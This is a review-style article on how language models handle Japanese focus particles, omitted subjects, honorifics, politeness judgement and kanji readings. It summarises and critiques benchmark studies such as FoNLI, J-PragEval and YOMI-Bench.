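FoNLI, the final test, has 5,737 problems: 2,305 labelled *yes*, 1,880 *no* and 1,552 *unknown*. It contains 2,752 different words, compared with 661 in JSeM, and covers 18 particles. Five of them mainly mean "only", and four (*mo*, *sae*, *sura* and *made*) mainly mean "also" or "even".

Some of the added problems use a particle with a different meaning. *Mo* after "who" and before a negative verb gives "no one", as in *Heya-ni-wa dare-mo i-nai* (room-in-TOPIC who-*mo* exist-NOT, "There is no one in the room"). *Nan-satsu-mo* means "several books". A model that always treated *mo* as "also" would get both wrong.

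The three native speakers who checked the problems could also reject a pair as ungrammatical or senseless. In the pilot study, which used the 7,763 problems from before this check, GPT-5.2 scored 71.9%, compared with 85.1% on FoNLI. The four other models in both studies also gained 12 or 13 percentage points. The prompts changed too, but the similar gains suggest that doubtful problems had lowered every model's score.

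Mikami and Yanaka tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and Swallow, all trained to follow instructions, and two 8B versions of LLM-jp-4, one of which reasons before answering. They also tested GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### Results without solved examples

The table shows percent accuracy and Average Pairwise Agreement (APA), which measures how consistently a model answers variants of the same problem. The last column is calculated from the overall score and the score on the 1,057 problems that involve a presupposition.

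| Model | All problems | APA | Presupposition problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1 | 0.927 | 41.5 | 95 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 82.9 | 0.961 | 34.0 | 94 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, reasoning | 79.4 | 0.937 | 30.6 | 90 |
| Llama 70B | 76.2 | 0.880 | 37.6 | 85 |
| Swallow 8B | 72.1 | 0.864 | 59.5 | 75 |
| Swallow 70B | 70.3 | 0.911 | 25.7 | 80 |
| Llama 8B | 52.2 | 0.916 | 53.6 | 52 |

In their text, Mikami and Yanaka report an accuracy of 70.3% and an APA of 0.911 for Swallow 8B, but their results table lists those figures for the 70B model.

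LLM-jp-4 8B came within about 2 points of GPT-5.2 and was slightly more consistent, which fits the idea that a large share of Japanese in training helps a model with Japanese particles. But its developers also trained it on parts of some datasets from their own test suite, so it may have had more practice with this kind of problem. Further training on Japanese did not reliably help Swallow, which did much better than its parent Llama at 8B but 6 points worse at 70B.

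The high APA values mean that most models gave the same answer when only the nouns and verbs changed. Most of their remaining errors involve particular kinds of inference. Presupposition problems make up 18% of FoNLI but more than 70% of the errors made by GPT-5.2 and by the LLM-jp-4 model that answers directly.

### Why do presuppositions cause so many errors?

Llama 8B scored higher than GPT-5.2 on presupposition problems, but it probably did not understand them better. It answered *yes* to most of the problems in FoNLI. *Yes* is the correct answer when the hypothesis states a presupposition of the premise, so a model that usually answers *yes* gets most of these problems right. Llama 8B was also about as accurate on the other problems as on the presupposition problems, which suggests that presuppositions made little difference to how it answered.

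Swallow 8B had the highest score, 59.5%, but its APA on these problems was only 0.676. It often changed its answer when the content words changed, so it had not learned the inference reliably. LLM-jp-4 8B was more consistent, with an APA of 0.915, but it was right only a third of the time and mostly made the same mistake whatever the content words were.

The results for individual particles show where the errors are concentrated.

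| Particle | Problems | GPT-5.2 | LLM-jp-4 8B | Llama 70B | Swallow 8B | Swallow 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mo* ("also") | 168 | 47.0 | 13.4 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 18.5 |
| *sae* ("even") | 168 | 28.3 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| *sura* ("even") | 160 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 13.2 |
| *made* ("even") | 148 | 44.9 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 44.0 | 7.4 |
| *shika* ("only") | 83 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 47.6 | 83.7 | 48.2 |
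| *dake* ("only") | 47 | 83.0 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 99.0 | 73.4 |

The high scores for *dake* are weak evidence that models understand presuppositions. Mikami and Yanaka's example, *Taro-dake-wa ki-ta* (Taro-only-TOPIC come-PAST), presupposes that no one other than Taro came. Adding *wa* makes this exclusion a presupposition, but "only" already excludes everyone else without it. A model can therefore answer correctly without accounting for the effect of *wa*.

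#### What the reasoning model wrote

Mikami and Yanaka read the output of the LLM-jp-4 model that writes out its reasoning. In one example, the premise was "Even Taro submitted a report", and the hypothesis was that someone other than Taro submitted one. The model concluded that the premise "does not specify whether others did or not". It seems to have considered only what the premise states directly.

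In other cases, the model identified the presupposition but treated "might" as cancelling it. Both mistakes lead the model to answer *unknown*. A model that accepts only what a sentence explicitly states will often make them, which may help explain why Swallow 70B did worse than the generally weaker Swallow 8B.

It is unclear whether such models miss the presupposition or detect it but don't count it as information from the premise. Researchers could test this by adding to the prompt that whatever a sentence presupposes counts as established. If accuracy rose sharply, the models were probably detecting what *mo* implies but applying too strict a standard.

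#### Asking a direct question

Mikami and Yanaka also turned 45 of the *mo* problems into ordinary questions. For example, given "Taro also submitted a report", the model had to answer whether anyone other than Taro had submitted one. Llama 70B answered 84% of the questions correctly and Llama 8B 64%. GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of LLM-jp-4 each answered only 9% correctly (4 of 45).

GPT-5.2's failure is striking because the question is simple. A Japanese speaker would normally answer *yes*, since whoever said the sentence would otherwise have had no reason to use *mo*. The Llama models' advantage may again come partly from a tendency to say *yes*, which is the correct answer in the one published example. The test is also small, and GPT-5.2 scored 47% on *mo* in the inference test, so the form of the question matters a lot.

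#### Are the expected answers right?

If native speakers disagree about whether "Even Taro came" implies that someone else came, a model that answers *unknown* may not be wrong. Mikami and Yanaka acknowledge that speakers may vary on *sae* ("even"), and they chose which problems to keep mainly by the majority judgements of their three annotators.

This is a reasonable reply, although a majority of three can't show how widely speakers share a judgement, and Mikami and Yanaka do not report a human score on the finished test. The results for *mo* are better evidence of a real weakness in the models, because the presupposition of *mo* is well established and no model scored above 53% on it.

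The expected answers for *shika* with "might" are open to a more specific objection. In one premise, a speaker uses *shika* to say that Ichiro was perhaps the only customer who came. Mikami and Yanaka hold that the speaker takes Ichiro's visit for granted, so they counted it as an error when the reasoning model answered that the visit was possible but not certain.

The model was right according to Ido and Kubota's analysis. They argue that a speaker can use *shika* to say that perhaps only Yoko's mother will come to the meeting, then add that her father may come instead. They find this slightly awkward but much better than the corresponding continuation with *mo*. But FoNLI has only 83 presupposition problems with *shika*, so this disagreement can't explain the low overall scores.

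### Similar sentences with different meanings

The models also did worse when the hypothesis looked like the premise but did not follow from it. Smaller models often failed on *shika* sentences paired with ordinary negative ones, while the larger models and LLM-jp-4 8B generally got them right.

All the models had trouble with pairs like this one:

| | Japanese | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | *Amerika-toka Kanada-toka-ni iki-tai.* | I want to go to places such as America and Canada. |
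| Hypothesis | *Amerika-to Kanada-ni iki-tai.* | I want to go to America and Canada. |
| Label | *unknown* | |

The label depends on reading America and Canada as only examples, so that the speaker may not want to go to both. Smith and Kobayashi (2017), in *Focusing on Coordination*, instead analyse *toka* in statements as a way of joining items in an incomplete list, roughly "America and Canada, among others". On that reading, the speaker seems to want to go to both, and *yes* would be the better answer. Answers marked wrong on this pair are therefore less clearly mistakes than those on *shika*.

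The pilot study includes an example in which the difference is a single case particle:

| Japanese | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Taro-wa migite-dake-o age-rareru.* | Taro-TOPIC right.hand-only-OBJECT raise-CAN | Taro can raise just his right hand. |
| *Taro-wa migite-dake-ga age-rareru.* | Taro-TOPIC right.hand-only-SUBJECT raise-CAN | The right hand is the only one Taro can raise. |

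With *o*, Taro can raise his right hand by itself and may be able to raise his left hand too, whereas with *ga*, he can't raise his left hand. The models tended to give the same answer for both, as the small BERT models did when *ga* and *o* were swapped in simpler sentences. The newer models' failure is less serious because this distinction is much subtler than who rescued whom.

In another group of problems, the hypothesis used a more specific word than the premise, such as "university student" instead of "student". The models often answered *yes* even though the hypothesis did not follow. These errors may have nothing to do with the particle.

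### Do solved examples help?

In one experiment, Mikami and Yanaka added a solved variant of the same problem to the prompt. In another, they added three examples with the same particle, one for each label. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model | No example | One variant of the same problem | One example of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 84.9 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 82.9 | 88.0 | 77.9 |
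| LLM-jp-4 8B, reasoning | 79.4 | 70.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 70B | 76.2 | 88.0 | 80.1 |
| Swallow 8B | 72.1 | 93.1 | 58.4 |
| Swallow 70B | 70.3 | 97.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama 8B | 52.2 | 51.8 | 66.4 |

Swallow 70B could have scored 97.6% by copying the example's label, which always matched the test problem's gold label, so the score may not reflect near-perfect understanding. Swallow showed the same pattern in the pilot study, where the researchers concluded that the example labels influenced it more than they influenced Llama.

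Copying may not explain all of the improvement. With one example of each label, Swallow 70B still scored 11 points higher than without examples, perhaps because the examples clarified the labels' meaning. Swallow 8B, however, scored 14 points lower, and its APA fell from 0.864 to 0.561. It evidently could not identify which of the three examples was relevant.

The pilot study also found that showing the models a variant of the same problem greatly improved accuracy on the hardest inferences, while showing them the three mixed examples helped little. This would happen if the models were copying the variant's label, but also if they could follow an inference only after seeing a nearly identical one.

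### How confident are the wrong answers?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model shows that it is unsure. To measure confidence, Mikami and Yanaka took the score z that a model gave each label just before answering and converted the scores into probabilities:

p(label) = exp(z_label) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) + exp(z_unknown)].

The confidence is the highest of the three probabilities. It can't be lower than one third, and it approaches 1 when the model assigns almost all of the probability to one label.

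They did this for four open models: Llama 70B, both Swallow models and the LLM-jp-4 model that answers directly. All four were generally more confident when they were right. But Swallow 8B gave 262 wrong answers with a confidence above 0.95, Swallow 70B gave 96, and LLM-jp-4 gave 214, roughly a fifth of its errors.

More than 60% of these confident errors involved a presupposition or a similar-looking pair. For Swallow 70B and LLM-jp-4, the share was over 90%. A developer who had people check only a model's less confident answers would therefore miss many errors specific to focus particles.

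Mikami and Yanaka describe the models' confidence as well calibrated. Strictly, this would mean that about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are correct, but they don't report such a comparison. Their results support the weaker claim that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers. They also note that these probabilities may be a poor measure for models trained on human feedback.

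When an answer was more confident, the model's preferred label usually stopped changing at an earlier layer. The correlation between confidence and this layer was −0.77 for Llama 70B but only −0.18 for Swallow 8B.

### Does *shika* look like negation inside the model?

Mikami and Yanaka suspected that models represent a *shika* sentence too much like an ordinary negative one. To test this, they asked each open model except the reasoning version of LLM-jp-4 to summarise sentences in one word. They recorded the list of numbers the model had computed just before producing that word. Such a list is called an embedding, and researchers compare two of them, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

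similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Mikami and Yanaka used 328 sets of three sentences like those about Taro at the start of this section. They expected the sentence with *shika* ("only Taro came") to be closer to its paraphrase with *dake* than to the negative sentence ("Taro did not come"), which contradicts it. In every model, the *shika* sentence was on average closer to the negative sentence.

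| Model | *Shika* and *dake* | *Shika* and negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.014 |
| Llama 70B | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.011 |
| Swallow 8B | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.028 |
| Swallow 70B | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.011 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.003 |

All five differences are statistically significant but very small. For LLM-jp-4, similarities typically varied by 0.013 to 0.015 between sentences, several times the difference of 0.003. In the pilot study, one of the sentences about raising a hand had an average similarity of 0.450 to 1,000 random sentences. The *shika* sentences are very close to both of their partners by comparison.

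The expected order is also debatable. *Shika* emphasises that other people did not come, so a one-word summary such as "absence" could suit both the *shika* sentence and the negative one. The version with *dake* describes the same facts but gives more weight to Taro's coming, so it is not a perfect paraphrase.

Mikami and Yanaka suggest that even highly accurate models rely more on surface similarity than on meaning in their internal representations. The embeddings alone are weak evidence for this, because LLM-jp-4 generally found the contradiction in the *shika* problems even though its embeddings had the same order as those of the other models.

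A better comparison would use a paraphrase that also has a negative verb, such as *Taro igai-wa ko-nakatta* (Taro other.than-TOPIC come-NOT.PAST, "No one other than Taro came"). If the *shika* sentence were still closer to "Taro did not come", the shared negative verb could not be the reason.

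## Can models supply omitted subjects and choose the right politeness?

Unlike *mo* or *shika*, an omitted subject leaves no word for the model to interpret. The verb often helps identify the subject, but verbs of giving, like honorific verbs, depend on who belongs to the speaker's group. A model that misjudges the group may therefore choose the wrong verb, the wrong subject or both.

### Who gave whom the book?

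Japanese has two common verbs for "give". *Ageru* describes giving away from the speaker's side, and *kureru* describes giving towards it. The speaker's side normally includes family when the other person is an outsider. *Morau* means "receive".

Suppose a friend asks whether Ken and Mari met yesterday, and the speaker answers *Un, hon-o kure-ta* (yes, book-OBJECT give-PAST). The answer names neither the giver nor the receiver. The table shows the most natural reading of this answer and two others, depending on which of the two is related to the speaker.

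| Answer | Ken is the speaker's brother | Mari is the speaker's sister |
|---|---|---|
| *Hon-o kure-ta.* | Mari gave Ken a book. | Ken gave Mari a book. |
| *Hon-o age-ta.* | Ken gave Mari a book. | Mari gave Ken a book. |
| *Hon-o morat-ta.* | Ken got a book from Mari. | Mari got a book from Ken. |

With *kure-ta*, the understood subject is Mari if the speaker belongs to Ken's family, and Ken if the speaker belongs to Mari's. The choice of verb also depends on the speaker's family. If Mari gave Ken a book, Ken's family would say *kure-ta* and Mari's would say *age-ta*. A translator who doesn't know the speaker's family can't tell which English sentence is right.

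Honorific verbs give similar clues. Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, describe a boss who asks whether any snacks are left. A junior employee answers *Nokori-wa itadaki-mashi-ta* (rest-TOPIC eat.HUMBLE-POLITE-PAST). The humble verb *itadaku* places the eater on the junior's side, but the junior may have eaten the snacks alone or with colleagues. The verb also shows deference to whoever brought the snacks, who could be the boss or another senior person. It narrows down the possibilities, but a reader needs to know the office situation to choose among them.

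### J-PragEval

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested several of these choices together. The test, J-PragEval, has 56 items for each of four tasks:

- **Honorifics:** choosing a verb form that suits the relationship, such as that between a junior employee and a client's senior manager.
- **Omitted subjects:** working out whom a short dialogue is about.
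- **In-group and out-group:** choosing between verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, or *iku* ("go") and *kuru* ("come").
- **Indirect refusal:** declining tactfully, for example with *chotto...* ("it's a little..."), instead of refusing outright.

Each item describes two situations and offers two ways to continue. For each situation, Braun compared the probability the model assigned to each continuation, averaged over its tokens, and recorded whether the more probable continuation changed with the situation. The flip rate is the share of items where it changed. Braun tested only TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese-specialised model from Sakana AI and the Swallow team. The table shows percentages.

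| Task | Correct in first situation | Correct in second situation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | 55.4 | 33.9 | 92.9 |
| Omitted subjects | 60.7 | 46.4 | 76.8 |
| In-group and out-group | 82.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Indirect refusal | 0.0 | 1.8 | 42.9 |

Braun treats the 93% flip rate for honorifics as the clearest success, but that rate is inconsistent with the other two columns, which appear to give the model's accuracy in each situation. A preference flips only when the model is right in both situations or wrong in both. On this reading, the model was right in the second situation on 33.9% of the items and wrong in the first on 44.6%, so at most 78.5% could have flipped. If both columns instead count how often the model preferred the same continuation, the limit is 89.3%, still below 93%. The figures for refusals conflict in the same way. Braun also reports a 0% score for refusals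 before adjusting for length, so the columns may mix adjusted and unadjusted results.

The flip rate is also flawed because a model that chose the wrong form every time would score 100%. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. They suggest that TinySwallow can partly handle verbs like *ageru* and *kureru*, but its average of about 54% on omitted subjects is close to chance.

Braun also trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal numbers which situation it had just read. They succeeded 96% of the time for honorifics but did no better than chance for omitted subjects and in-group verbs. Braun infers that the model works out the latter two only as it writes. This is possible, but 56 items are very few for training a classifier. Braun attributes the 95% accuracy for refusals partly to unintended differences in wording between the two situations, which could also have contributed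 to the result for honorifics.

Braun wrote the items for this version of the test, called version 0, from reference works on Japanese. Independent native speakers have not checked them, though they are due to check the next version. The results are therefore preliminary, and because they cover only one small model, they are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

### Do models know who is missing?

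There seems to be little other evidence on how well current models identify omitted subjects in Japanese. "An analysis of large language models' ability to resolve Japanese zero anaphora" (Nozue, Ishizuki and colleagues, 2024; in Japanese, title roughly translated) found that GPT-4 did this poorly. "Zero anaphora" is the linguists' term for such omissions. GPT-4's errors suggested that it lacked knowledge of which verbs take phrases marked with *o* and *ni*, and of which kinds of noun fit with *ni*. But the task was also hard for specialised systems, the best of which had an F1 score of about 64%.

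Writers have the opposite problem of deciding what they can leave out. *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (2024) collected judgements on more than 2,000 examples from a large Japanese corpus. The annotators generally agreed with one another and with the original writers. GPT-4 and several smaller models had trouble with some types of omission.

Translation into English can reveal whether a model has identified an omitted subject, since English normally requires one. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, systems often give a person the wrong gender or swap who did what. However, a translator can use the passive to avoid saying who did something, as when *Kinō kuruma-o shūri-shi-ta* (yesterday car-OBJECT repair-PAST) becomes "The car was repaired yesterday".

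GPT-4o often translates Japanese naturally even when it fails to identify the subjects and objects that a sentence leaves out. Nozue, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2025) asked it to identify omitted subjects and objects that earlier sentences had mentioned, and then to translate the same passages. When it had failed to identify the missing person or thing, it was less likely to supply the missing words in its translation, and it sometimes used a passive or turned the verb into a noun. English readers could still infer the right person or thing from the translations without explicit subjects. A good translation is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify an omitted subject.

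#### The nearest comparison: Chinese

Chinese speakers also omit pronouns freely, and researchers have tested newer models on these omissions in more detail. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) asked seven models to translate into English 120 Chinese passages with 269 omitted pronouns. Two bilingual annotators judged whether the models translated each one correctly.

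The researchers then repeated the test twice. The first time, they told the models that the text contained omitted pronouns and asked them to take care. The second time, they marked where each pronoun was omitted. The table shows the percentage of omitted pronouns that five of the models translated correctly from Chinese.

| Model | Ordinary text | Warned about omissions | Omissions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
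| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 34.2 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.5 | 39.8 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 65.4 |
| o4-mini | 38.1 | 50.4 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6 | 54.9 | 79.0 |

On ordinary text, every model got more than half of the pronouns wrong. In one passage, apparently from a telephone call, the speaker says that a child misses his uncle. DeepSeek-R1 supplied "I" instead of the omitted "he", as if the speaker were the one thinking of the uncle.

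Marking the omissions more than doubled the scores of the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They could often work out who was missing but did not detect the omissions on their own. In a separate test that supports this explanation, Li and colleagues asked the models to find every omission in a document, and the best F1 score was only 38 out of 100.

The low scores on ordinary text may exaggerate the problem slightly, because the models translated short passages without seeing the whole document. But DeepSeek-R1 got 79% right with the omissions marked, so the passages must have contained enough information to fill in most of them. Li and colleagues also left out the most expensive reasoning models, which might have done better.

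These results may not carry over to Japanese, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. Chinese ordinarily uses the same verb for "give" whether the speaker is giving or receiving, and its verbs have no honorific endings, so a Chinese sentence has fewer clues than a Japanese one about who is missing. Omissions in Japanese could be easier to resolve for a model that uses these clues, but a model that doesn't detect an omission is unlikely to use them.

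### Changing a verb to suit the relationship

Most earlier tests of honorifics separated grammar from social knowledge. JCoLA, for example, treats respectful verbs as a matter of agreement between subject and verb. Sekizawa and Yanaka tested both together by telling GPT-3 who uses honorifics for whom and giving it a sentence whose verbs might need changing. If the speaker uses honorifics for Tanaka, *Tanaka-ga uketoru* ("Tanaka receives") should become *Tanaka-ga o-uketori-ni-naru*. If the two are on casual terms, the sentence should stay as it is.

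They gave one version of GPT-3 only instructions and trained another on 273 simple examples. The table shows the percentage of sentences each version got right. Some of the complex sentences belong to two categories.

| Sentences | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 21.2 | 99.0 |
| Object before subject | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| One clause inside another | 11.5 | 32.6 |
| Indirect speech | 16.8 | 23.1 |
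| Direct speech | 10.0 | 29.3 |

The instructions, which called for "correct honorifics", are partly to blame for the scores in the middle column. GPT-3 usually just added the polite ending *-masu*, which Japanese speakers also count as a kind of honorific, although it doesn't express respect for Tanaka.

In Sekizawa and Yanaka's results, the trained model got fewer than half of each type of complex sentence right. These figures don't support their conclusion that it generally coped with complex sentences, except those with direct speech.

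Direct speech is hard because the model has to keep track of whose words it is writing. In one example, Takahashi ranks above Kimura, who ranks above the speaker. The speaker reports Takahashi's remark that Kimura is going home. Without quotation marks, the speaker should use the respectful verb *o-kaeri-ni-naru*. Inside quotation marks, the verb should be the plain *kaeru*, because Takahashi would use that form about someone of lower rank. GPT-3 kept the respectful form inside the quotation.

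GPT-3 is long obsolete, but *Do Large Language Models Understand Japanese Honorifics Based on Contextual Information?* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2024) extended the work to GPT-4 and other models. It added a task in which the model judged whether the honorifics in a sentence were acceptable. It also added more natural sentences from an existing collection. In the conversion task, the models still did worse on complicated sentences than on simple ones.

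More recent work looks at whole emails. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *JaSocial*, point out that writers need different forms for superiors, colleagues and subordinates, and that people disagree about which uses are acceptable. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026) uses JaSocial to automatically score emails written by models. It concludes that current models have a limited ability to capture cultural nuance.

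### Would a Japanese supervisor accept the email?

GPT-4.5 did fairly well when native speakers judged its Japanese translations. For *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), American employees of a technology company wrote five emails to a supervisor, one each to ask for more time, decline an event outside working hours, disagree with a deadline, apologise for sending wrong data and give thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each email with three prompts. Fifty native speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7 without seeing the English.

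| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only for a translation | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Describes the sender and recipient and asks for a polite tone | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

For tone, both longer prompts did significantly better than the basic one, but the small difference between them could be due to chance. Telling the model only that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor gave most of the improvement. For willingness to comply, only the prompt with the etiquette rules did significantly better than the basic one.

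All these differences are small, and even the basic translations scored well above the middle of the scale. The raters saw no emails by Japanese writers, so it isn't clear whether a native speaker would score higher than 5.83.

Tenzer and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 had no trouble leaving out subjects when it translated emails into Japanese. The English emails contained 19 expressions centred on the writer, such as "I", and the basic translations had none. Leaving out a subject is easier than working out who an omitted subject is, because the English text already identified the subject.

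Forms of address were a clearer weakness. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added *-san* or *-sama*, but Japanese business etiquette calls for a family name and job title. The longer prompts largely corrected this. The English emails gave only first names, so part of the problem was missing information that no translator could have guessed.

The longest prompt also produced requests such as *go-kentō itadake-nai deshō ka*, literally "could I not humbly receive your consideration?" The verb is again *itadaku*, here used as the humble counterpart of *morau* ("receive"). The writer asks to receive a favour instead of telling the supervisor what to do.

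Making a translation more polite sometimes made it less accurate. In the email asking for more time, the American writer explains that a colleague has not yet updated the data. The translation with etiquette rules added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as a Japanese way of softening a request. The phrase also makes the writer admit a fault that the original doesn't mention, and the raters could not have noticed this because they never saw the English.

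### Can a model judge politeness?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use one model to score another's politeness. The best evidence on how reliable these scores are comes from Korean, which, like Japanese, marks politeness towards the listener at the end of the sentence. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants that had to use one of three speech levels: casual (*hae*), polite but informal (*haeyo*) or formal (*hapsyo*).

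They asked eight models to judge whether Korean responses kept to the required level, and compared the verdicts with the majority view of three people. They then added a simple rule-based program that rejected a response if any sentence ending belonged to the wrong level, and the models judged only the responses that passed. The table shows average agreement with people, where 1 is perfect.

| Korean level | Model alone | Model with rule |
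|---|---|---|
| Casual (*hae*) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Polite, informal (*haeyo*) | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Formal (*hapsyo*) | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Without the rule, the judges often confused the two polite levels. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on only 48% of the formal examples, and three other judges on 39%. People accepted 21 of those 54 examples, which is also 39%, so these three judges may have accepted everything polite. The 0.94 figure may be slightly too high, because Jeong and colleagues added the rule after seeing the judges' mistakes on the same examples.

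The same confusion appeared in the assistants' own responses. Across 11 models, responses kept to the casual level 87% of the time, the formal level 66% and the informal polite level 55%. GPT-5.1's rates were 99%, 71% and 81%, respectively.

Some models used as judges give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same item more than once. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compares how people and models rate the writers of Japanese emails on qualities such as being approachable and considerate. In a pilot, each model rated ten items three times, with settings meant to remove randomness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini failed this consistency check, and the study left them out.

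A rule like the Korean one would solve only part of the problem in Japanese. A program can easily check whether a sentence ends in *-masu*, but not whether a humble or respectful verb suits the subject. The humble *ashita ukagai-masu* ("will visit tomorrow") is polite if the visitor is the speaker but rude if the visitor is the client, so a judge has to identify the omitted subject to tell whether the verb is appropriate.

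## Can models read kanji aloud and cope with Japanese typing errors?

A kanji does not show its pronunciation, so a model that learns only from text has to learn pronunciations from passages where the writer also gives the word in kana, as dictionaries do. Knowing the pronunciation helps with writing lyrics or preparing text for a speech synthesiser. It may also help with typing errors, because most people type Japanese by sound, and some mistakes make sense only to a reader who knows how the wrong word sounds.

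Japan's official list of kanji for everyday use has 2,136 characters. According to Mibayashi, Takamura and Yanaka (2026), in *YOMI-Bench*, 803 of them have one reading and 1,333 (62%) have more than one. In Chinese, only about 10% of characters do. The word usually determines which reading applies, as with the character 覚:

| Word | Pronunciation | Meaning | Reading of 覚 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 覚醒 | *kakusei* | awakening | *kaku* |
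| 覚える | *oboeru* | memorise | *obo* |
| 覚める | *sameru* | wake up | *sa* |

Sometimes a reader has to work out where the words begin and end before reading them aloud. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (Koriyama, 2026) gives the example 米原発, which is read *bei-genpatsu* ("American nuclear power plant") if divided after the first character and *Maibara-hatsu* ("departing from Maibara") if divided after the second.

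### Knowing a reading and using it

YOMI-Bench covers 100 kanji with one reading and 100 with several. Its seven tasks fall into four types: judging whether a given reading is correct, producing a reading, choosing a rhyme from four options, and producing a rhyme. In this test, words rhyme if they have the same vowels in the same order, so *kakusei* rhymes with *gakusei* ("student").

Mibayashi and colleagues tested one multilingual open model, four Japanese-specialised ones and five commercial ones, and averaged each score over five prompts. The table shows percent accuracy on all but the yes/no questions.

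| Model | Read kanji with one reading | Read kanji with several | Choose rhyme (kanji) | Choose rhyme (hiragana) | Produce rhyme (hiragana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 46.8 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 65.2 |
| Swallow 8B | 82.2 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 50.2 | 84.8 |
| ELYZA 8B | 79.0 | 43.8 | 30.4 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 7.2B | 80.0 | 51.7 | 22.8 | 26.2 | 16.6 |
| LLM-jp-3 13B | 89.6 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 9.8 |
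| Mistral Medium | 80.2 | 54.1 | 34.6 | 57.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 69.4 | 58.2 | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.2 | 86.3 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 78.0 |

Every model did worse on kanji with several readings, but Swallow 8B lost 31 points while GPT-5 lost less than 2. The smaller models seem to have learned many readings without reliably producing the one the word requires.

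Part of the smaller models' loss may come from the form of their answers. In the prompts that Mibayashi and colleagues published in a Japanese version of the paper, the model has to give the reading of one character within a word, and its answer must match exactly. For 覚 in 覚える, a model that answered *oboeru* instead of *obo* would presumably get no credit. This problem is probably more common among kanji with several readings, because many of them are also used to write verb stems. GPT-5's score shows that a strong model can tell that it should give only the character's reading.

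The yes/no questions are a weaker test of whether a model can choose between a kanji's readings, because the incorrect readings apparently came from other characters. A model could reject those without knowing which reading suits the word. For kanji with several readings, GPT-4o answered 94% of these questions correctly but produced the right reading only 69% of the time.

A model could read kanji correctly but still fail to use the readings to choose rhymes. LLM-jp-3 13B read 90% of the single-reading kanji correctly but chose the right rhyme for words made of such kanji only 28% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o read 96% correctly and chose the right rhyme in hiragana 26% of the time.

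GPT-4o's result is strange, because hiragana spells out the sounds and should make the task easier. GPT-4o scored 58% on the kanji version, so it could often compare vowels. The scoring program looks for a letter from A to D in the model's output, so GPT-4o may have answered in some other form, though tokenization could also have contributed. GPT-5 made almost no errors in either version.

The paper states that the Japanese-specialised models were almost incapable of producing rhymes, but this contradicts its own results table. The description fits the two LLM-jp models, which scored 17% and 10%, but Swallow 8B scored 85%, the highest of the ten models and 7 points above GPT-5. The test had only about 100 questions, so Swallow's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance, but its score is too high for chance to explain its success at the task.

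Even so, poor rhymes can score well. The scoring compares only vowels, so it accepts words that do not exist. One commercial model answered *setsuna* ("moment") with *meguya*, which has the right vowels but is not a word. Mibayashi and colleagues also describe no rule against repeating the input, and a repeat would match perfectly. That might help explain how Ministral 8B, the worst reader of the ten, scored 65%.

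### Reading whole sentences

Newer models make very few mistakes when they read kanji in ordinary sentences. Koriyama asked more than 30 models for the kana readings of 3,000 sentences and compared them with readings that people had written. The error rate is

(wrong kana + missing kana + extra kana) ÷ kana in the correct reading.

Koriyama tested each model in two ways. In "parse" mode, the model split the sentence into words and gave each word's reading, and a program then applied fixed pronunciation rules, such as pronouncing the topic particle, spelled *ha*, as *wa*. In "direct" mode, the model had to apply these rules itself. Most models made fewer errors in parse mode, so some errors in direct mode come from misapplying the rules rather than misreading kanji.

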